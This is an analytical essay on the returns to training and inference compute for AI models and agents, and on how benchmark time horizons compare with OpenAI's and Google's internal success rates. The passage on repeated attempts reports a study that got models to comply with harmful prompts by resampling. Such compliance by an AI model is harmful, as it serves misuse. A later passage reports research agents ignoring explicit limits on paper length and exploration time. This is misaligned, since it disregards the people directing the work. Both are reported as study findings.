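Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to spend training compute. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated the returns in late 2025 from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The charts show accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition. The last column of the table converts Ord's readings into odds:

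| Type of compute | Increase | Accuracy | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 21 |

Ord concludes that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Measuring gains in odds instead of percentage points also supports this result. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute roughly doubled the odds of solving an AIME problem.

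These gains were cheap at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of the training cost. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of the original training for o1 and 10% for o3, so this tenfold increase raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two stages cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages already cost the same for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ran out.

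He also estimates how much reinforcement learning would have to be scaled up to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which he equates with 100 times the original training compute. He says Jones and a later study both equate this with about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, he concludes that it would need a million times the compute.

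This last figure is less certain than the comparison with inference. Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the inference compute, so 100 times would replace about 225 times. By Ord's rule, the factor for reinforcement learning would then be about 50,000. That is still very large, but it is a twentieth of Ord's estimate, and it assumes that the trade-off Jones measured in Hex holds for language models.

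Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees with much of his analysis but objects that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. The training curves come from one company and one type of mathematics test. Ord also compares o3 with GPT-5 on software and science questions, but he has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement-learning compute. He notes only that the gap between the two models would be consistent with a tenfold increase in that compute.

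Epoch AI also objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Ord's curves show how much capability improves with more compute using the methods of 2024 and 2025. Better methods could produce the same gain with less compute, even if each method has diminishing returns to compute.

Both expected growth in reinforcement-learning compute to slow. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that this compute could grow tenfold every few months only until it made up most of a training run, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow no faster than total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months. If Ord's curves still held, developers would need that long to double the odds of success on AIME-like problems through extra reinforcement-learning compute alone.

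### Training on easier problems

Results on easy problems can predict results on hard ones, but that doesn't mean training on easy problems teaches a model to solve hard ones. Truong and colleagues applied ability estimates from some questions to others, but did not train models on the easy half and test them on the hard half. Jones's forecasts from small boards held for large ones, but the agents trained on each board size separately.

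The difference matters for reinforcement learning because a model learns little from problems it never solves. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite several recent methods that address this by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution during training. If that raised its success rate to one in ten, it would need only about ten. Because the hint makes the problem easier, researchers would have to test the model on similar problems without it to show that the skill carries over.

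Hints don't help if a program can't check the answer. Zhan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and coding because models already succeed at them often enough, but fail too often at writing. However, their test counts any departure from the original text as a failure, and a good essay doesn't have to match an existing one. The harder problem in writing may be recognising a success. Ord's estimates come from problems whose answers a program can check, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning would improve an essay or a research plan.

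## Gains from more computation per task

A trained model can use more or less computation on each task. It can spend longer on a single run, reasoning further and reacting to the results of what it tries. It can make several independent attempts, one of which may be right. A group of agents can also work on the task together and exchange messages. All three methods cost more, and each has its own obstacle. A long run can get stuck, independent attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer, and agents in a group have to coordinate.

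### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied longer runs on seven benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five of them. The models could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. In half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual level:

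| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

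The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The other two benchmarks test hacking, with budgets of up to 50 and 100 million tokens. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the token limit.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. The software gains in the table are small because they start from the top of the usual range, by which point the models had already made most of their progress.

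On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI explains that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that a medical answer can't be checked this way. McFadyen and colleagues say the models may also have lacked the knowledge, or the language model grading the answers may have failed to detect further improvement.

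A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026), on 15 hard coding tasks, supports the explanation about checking. Using reasoning alone, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 73% with 5,000. When it could revise its code in response to feedback, its success rate rose from 58% to 93%, and then to nearly 100% with 20,000 tokens. The size of the difference is uncertain, because dividing the budget differently raised the success rate of reasoning alone to 87%.

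AISI's curves reflect more generous conditions than ordinary use. They count a task as solved once any submission is correct, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Telling the model which answers are wrong also raises success rates. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't provide this feedback.

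### How many tokens a longer task needs

AISI also compared human working time with the tokens that agents used, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model. The number of tokens followed a power law in human time *t*:

tokens = c · t^e

The fitted exponent *e* was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1).

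AISI illustrates this with tasks that take a minute, an hour and a week, which use thousands, millions and billions of tokens respectively. These figures rise too fast for the fitted exponent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 would mean 60 times as many tokens, but even going from 9,999 tokens to a million is a hundredfold increase. The fitted exponent is the better guide, though AISI has yet to publish the full analysis.

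The estimated exponent could be too low or too high. Tasks that need more tokens than the budget allows never appear among the successes, which lowers the estimate. But short tasks have more successful runs, so the smallest token count among those runs is more likely to be unusually low, which raises the estimate.

If the exponent is at most 1, longer tasks don't need more tokens per minute of human work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending per task can rise. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. The second kind of growth can't continue for long before a person becomes cheaper. AISI's power law describes the effect of task size, so it can't show whether spending relative to human cost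 is rising too.

Some newer agents put more work into larger tasks, unlike the models that reasoned less as Shojaee's puzzles approached the point of collapse. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tests agents on arranging the components of analog circuits. OpenAI's agents made more tool calls on circuits with more components (correlations of 0.66 and 0.68), and their scores fell less on larger circuits than those of open-weight models (downloadable by anyone). But total token use was a poor predictor of success. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 35 million.

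### Why a fixed budget exaggerates the decline

If longer tasks need more tokens, giving every task the same token budget can exaggerate how much performance falls with task length, because the budget runs out on the longest tasks first. Suppose a task needs a million tokens per hour of human work, and a model with enough tokens would solve 60% of two-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, it would still solve 60% of the two-hour tasks but none of the four-hour ones.

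Real runs vary in length, so the drop is less abrupt, but the token budget has a large effect on measured ability. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' from about 2 hours to 14.

The token budget was only one constraint. If models had failed only because they ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times as large would have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long, given an exponent of 1 or less, but the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before its limit of 100 million.

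McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from larger budgets, solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. On three benchmarks, the additional solvable tasks were clearly concentrated among the harder ones. Testing with a low budget can therefore understate both what models can do and how fast they are improving. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

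### The cost of a success

AISI's power law uses only successful runs, but a user also pays for the failures. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) gives a formula from Erol and colleagues for the expected cost of a correct answer when attempts are independent:

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

As tasks get longer, the cost per attempt rises and the probability falls, so the cost per success can rise much faster than task length. Take a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, and assume that tokens are proportional to task length and that an attempt at a one-hour task costs $1. The table uses both the simple logistic curve and the constant hazard rate from Ord's first model:

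| Task length | Cost per attempt | Cost per success, logistic | Cost per success, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.30 |
| 1 hour | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| 4 hours | $4 | $20 | $64 |
| 8 hours | $8 | $72 | $2,048 |

When a task's length increases from one hour to eight, the cost of having a person do it would rise about eightfold, while the model's cost rises 36-fold on one curve and about 1,000-fold on the other. This comparison assumes that the model starts from scratch after each failure. An agent that kept its useful work and fixed the mistake would cost less.

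Long runs can also be expensive because a model normally processes its whole history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds the same amount of text, the total text processed grows roughly with *n*². AISI's software limited this growth by replacing older text with a summary. In AISI's earlier hacking tests, average costs ranged from under $1 per run on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

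### Repeated attempts

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 459 give 99%. The table shows four problems of different difficulty and the average across them:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
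|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

The chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems improves far more slowly, by about 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts, because the easier problems are soon solved, leaving the harder ones.

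*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to explain an earlier finding by Brown and colleagues. Across a set of maths problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. When the success rate is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Halving that share then takes four times as many attempts if b is 0.5, and 16 times as many if b is 0.25.

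Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a power law appears if the set contains enough very hard problems. Specifically, the power law has exponent *b* if the density of problems with single-attempt success rate *p* behaves like p^(b−1) as *p* approaches zero. Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds.

They checked this by testing small Pythia language models on 128 maths problems and by trying to make several models comply with 159 harmful prompts. The gains were exponential on individual problems and prompts. One small Llama model improved faster than any power law on the harmful prompts because it complied with every one within the allowed attempts, leaving no very hard prompts.

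Diminishing returns on a benchmark can therefore come from its mix of problems. But more attempts won't help if the model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero, and after a thousand failures we still can't tell whether the chance is zero or one in a million.

The formula also assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer. Where no automatic check exists, people often take the most frequent answer instead. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. More attempts then make the vote more likely to choose that wrong answer. Brown and colleagues, as quoted by METR, report that voting and automatic scoring of answers both level off after several hundred attempts. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) found that checking the individual claims in each answer often gave steadier gains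 than voting, though not at every budget.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a fixed number of tokens is better spent on one run or divided among ten. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
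| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Starting afresh helped most on HealthBench, where a larger budget for a single run had hardly helped. Revising an answer there added 14 points over the first submission, but models made 90% of that gain within three submissions. On the three benchmarks that involve tools and longer work, dividing the budget among separate runs helped only near the largest budgets, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress.

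Newer models benefited less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with separate runs, but the comparison used only 12 problems, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two approaches at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings of the agents' solutions. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating a single separate attempt, and those odds correspond to a 400-point difference.

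Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, solutions kept improving as agents used more tokens. A single long run at first gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, then less. This favors letting an agent work until its gains slow to the rate of independent attempts, then starting a new run. Elo measures only how often one solution beats another, so ratings can rise steadily even when the improvements are too small to matter.

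### Many agents in parallel

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that agents working in parallel increase speed much more than ability. A thousand agents can finish a thousand separate jobs at once, but he expects them to help far less with a single hard problem. He distinguishes power-law returns, where each doubling of output takes the same multiple of agents, from weaker logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in agents brings only a fixed gain.

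Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. Forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement rely on much better returns. In one model he cites, by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. He also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1. But this is weak evidence about teamwork, because not all of these tokens went to teams of agents, and the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available.

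Controlled comparisons of teams with single agents give him some support. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on two sets of reasoning questions. With the same amount of compute, a single agent did as well as or better than teams in almost every case. The researchers attribute this to agents losing information each time they pass on their results. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more.

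A larger group of agents can even do worse than a smaller one. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report, describes a game from researchers at NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group must agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The game rewards agreement, however, whereas a group searching for a proof needs only one member to find it.

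The best evidence against Naam comes from a much larger group of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. Measuring that would require runs with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem.

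Speed and ability are also hard to separate at this scale. The run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. If a single agent could have found the proof in that time, the swarm added only speed, but without that speed the search would have been impractical.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* gives a reason to expect better returns than in earlier experiments. According to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and rewards them for reaching goals together. The Stanford study's results may not apply to agents that have learned to organise themselves, because it used models from 2025 in team structures that the researchers had designed.

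Even trained agents can't divide every task. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish more than ten times as fast as one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that people forecasting automated research need to estimate both how much effort is available and how much of it a field can use at once.

### When a person becomes better value

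METR's expenditure horizon measures these diminishing returns in dollars. It is the largest *x* at which s_A(x), the agent's result after spending *x* dollars, is at least s_H(x), a person's result after spending the same amount.

In its July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR (2026) first estimated the human curve. Two contributors had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the model's estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own. The figure of $2,500 for each further 1% is based on these estimates. The cost per 1% stayed roughly constant as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

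The agents' curves flattened. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0 because their apparent gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, but only by a roughly constant amount for each doubling of spending. At $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 means it had gained about 1.3% by that point, most of its final 1.5%.

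The horizons depend heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The costs aren't fully comparable either, because experiments on graphics processors made up 70–90% of the agents' spending, while the human figure covers only labor. METR left out the contributors' computing costs because they were modest, at $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. It thinks a more economical setup would make the agents cheaper without greatly changing the horizons or the largest gain the agents could reach.

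METR thinks the gains flatten because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, adding a second agent or doubling the budget helps little. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and would have rejected the others, mostly because they were too brittle.

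The starting point also put the agents at a disadvantage because it already included improvements found by AI. METR (2026) notes in an earlier post that AI agents had set four recent records by April 2026. Agents might therefore show longer horizons on a fresh problem. The study also measured agents working alone, and METR expects that a person who used them well could do better than a person or agents alone.

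## Success by task length in real work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Lee points out that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks and people, that goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In late 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their own agents succeed on this kind of work, sorted by how long each task would take a person.

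### OpenAI's internal record

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, so the company has a large record of real requests. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) estimates success rates from this record. An AI system that OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier" judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

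A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 23 and 22 percentage points, but the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks, compared with 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. These figures therefore give no sign that progress was weaker on longer tasks.

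Two bands are enough to fit a rough logistic curve if every task is treated as being at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale (about 2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 40 minutes). In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success (a steepness *b* of about 1.0). In October, it reduced the odds by only 37% (*b* of about 0.66). METR's figures for four models from 2025 implied values between 0.6 and 1.0, so success fell with task length about as steeply in OpenAI's work as in METR's tests.

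The October curve falls to 50% success at a task length of a little over 2 hours, much shorter than METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which was about a working week.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the rates in either direction. Suppose that only 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 46% of those, about 28, succeeded. The success rate for all 100 could then be from 28% to 68%. Open-ended work is more likely to have an unclear outcome, so the published rates probably describe work that is easier to check. The classifier can also make mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such errors, the rates are too high.

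In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks are longer than any in the table, and in October agents working alone failed about two-thirds of even the 4–8 hour tasks. The announcement is compatible with that failure rate only because the intern works under human direction. In the September data, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

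### Differences between kinds of work

The November update also breaks the results down by kind of work. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds the figures for technical questions and for building environments:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
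| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Success rates differ by 54 percentage points between the top and bottom rows of the table, and by 11 between the two length bands in October. On the October curve, a task would have to become about 40 times longer for success to drop from 79% to 25%. Someone deciding whether to give a job to one of these agents would therefore learn more from the kind of job it is than from whether it takes three hours or six.

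Some of the spread in success rates between kinds of work may still come from task length. If a typical request to monitor a training run would take a person 20 minutes and a typical request for inference code would take a day, part of the gap in their success rates comes from the usual decline on longer tasks. Comparing kinds of work at a fixed task length would show how much.

Uneven progress across kinds of work can also flatten the overall curve. Suppose half of all tasks are monitoring and half are coding, and agents start with a one-hour horizon on both, with *b* equal to 1. If the monitoring horizon then grows to eight hours and the coding horizon stays the same, the combined 50% horizon grows 2.8-fold, from 60 minutes to 170. The combined 80% horizon only about doubles, from 15 minutes to 31, because agents still fail short coding tasks as often as before. This could be one reason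 OpenAI's curve was flatter in October than in March.

### How much of the rise came from better models

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The September post gives some evidence of this. Between January and August, agent use grew in every category of research work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two tasks with the highest success rates in the table.

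A change in the mix of tasks could greatly change an agent's overall success rate. For example, an agent that succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks would have an overall success rate of 30% if monitoring made up a tenth of its work and coding the rest. If monitoring grew to half, the rate would rise to 52%, although the agent would be no better at either task.

Changes in what researchers delegated could also have hidden some of the improvement. OpenAI says that researchers had begun to hand over both longer tasks and higher-level ones. Sorting by length corrects only for the longer tasks. If October's three-hour tasks required more judgment than March's, an unchanged success rate would mean that the agents had improved. The published rates can't show which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by testing the agents it used in March on a sample of October's requests.

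The researchers were also using much more computation. At list prices, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Infobae reports that each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Some of the added computation went to more tasks, and some may have gone to longer runs or repeated attempts at the same task. AISI found that agents solve more tasks when they can use more computation, so success rates could have risen somewhat even with the same models.

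### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google concluded that overall there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although AI is automating some components with people still involved.

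In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared both companies' data with benchmark horizons. He reads the companies' charts as showing 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, benchmarks would suggest horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that the benchmark charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

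Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in this comparison using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. The longest one he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, less than half the ratio he reports. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so a horizon above 4 hours is plausible, but nobody had measured it.

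Using an 80% success rate also makes the real-world figures look especially short. At 50%, the rough October curve gives a little over 2 hours, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. Even the 2-hour figure is only about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

### The adjustment for impossible requests

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He says his conclusions don't depend much on the size of this adjustment.

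Some adjustment is reasonable, because a small share of impossible requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours on requests that can be completed, with *b* equal to 1, so that its 80% horizon is 1 hour. The table shows what happens if some requests at every length are impossible:

| Impossible requests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
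| None | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 48 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 24 minutes | None |

If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them. The measured 80% horizon then depends more on how people write requests than on how capable the agent is. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible requests, so it would be a safer basis for comparing real work with benchmarks.

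Ambiguity is arguably part of real work and shouldn't be excluded. A good colleague asks what a vague request means, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed in a way that matters to the user. Excluding unsolvable requests and broken tools is easier to justify, because a person would fail on those too. The adjustment for ambiguity should therefore cover only those cases that a capable person would also have got wrong, and estimating their share would require people to attempt a sample of the requests.

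### Expert speed and estimated times

METR's contractors were new to the projects they worked on, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be as much as ten times faster. At that speed, a task that takes the contractors 160 minutes would take the expert 16.

A tenfold difference would explain most of the gaps Naam found, although he replies that they are "not a mere ten-fold". It would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. Vague requests, missing context and stricter standards could plausibly account for the rest.

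This explanation works only if OpenAI's estimated times are for an expert who already knows the code, in which case Naam's comparison uses two different units. The September post describes the times as "the estimated time a human would take" and doesn't specify whether that person knows the code. If the estimates are for a capable newcomer, both sides of the comparison use roughly the same unit and expertise explains little of the gap.

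The time estimates could also be wrong. In its NanoGPT study, METR raised a language model's estimates of human effort by 58%. An error of the same size here would turn 16 minutes into about 25, which would close only a small part of the 33-fold gap. The two kinds of work are different enough, though, that the error here could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

A manager at OpenAI who used METR's benchmark horizon to decide how long an agent can work unsupervised would see far more failures than expected, whether the cause is expert speed, vague requests or weaker performance on messy work. Knowing the cause would help show whether agents lack some ability that real work needs and benchmarks don't test.

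### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that real-world performance is falling further behind the forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, and more slowly than in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research. He says the original scenario now overstates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100. The forecasters had warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly, and they have since revised their forecasts.

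If the ratio between real and benchmark horizons is constant, progress on both could be equally fast. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, as Naam acknowledges, and an exponential trend would cover that within a few years. His claim about growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

Rough curves through OpenAI's two published bands put the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tests. But when extended to 80% success, the same curves show hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

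The second comparison is much less reliable. Tasks of 13 or 16 minutes are far outside the two bands, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 13 to 21. Naam had OpenAI's full chart, but his comparison covers only four months. Changes in delegation would also affect it. If researchers began to trust agents with vaguer short requests, the 80% horizon could stay the same even as the agents improved.

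The 80% horizon also grew more slowly in METR's figures for four models from 2025, so its slow growth is not unique to real work.

Both companies' records also cover unusual workplaces. The users are AI researchers, many of whom know the agents well and can adapt their own tools to work with them. Most of the work involves code, which developers have trained models on heavily. Success rates could be lower for lawyers or accountants, or higher if their requests are more routine. Naam could not add Anthropic to the comparison because the company has not published similar data and METR's investigation there was published with key evidence redacted.

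### Useful agents that often fail

Agents that reach 80% success only on short tasks can still be very useful to people who know how to check their work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. These were hypothetical choices by employees of a company that sells such agents.

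An unreliable agent can be worth using. If a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of doing it, delegating saves an average of 1 hour 23 minutes, before counting the time spent writing the request and checking the result. If those take half an hour, the researcher still saves an average of 53 minutes. If checking takes two hours, delegating wastes time on average. The agent's value depends on checking time as well as its success rate, and neither a 50% nor an 80% time horizon includes checking time.

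The researchers were much less impressed with the agents' judgment, saying that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone builds on it. They attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November update, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

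### Two research questions without a clear answer

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested this kind of judgment directly. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave these to AI agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power, and each had to produce a paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the questions, reviewed the resulting papers and clearly rejected both.

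The original papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers call the method a "shadow evaluation". They spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

The two agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Their own AI-generated reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of looking for a better approach. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length and rules about how much time to spend exploring.

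The two rejections alone don't show whether the cause was open-endedness or length. Three months of work is about 500 hours. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have about a 3% chance of success on a task that long, so the simple curve predicts two failures even for a well-defined task.

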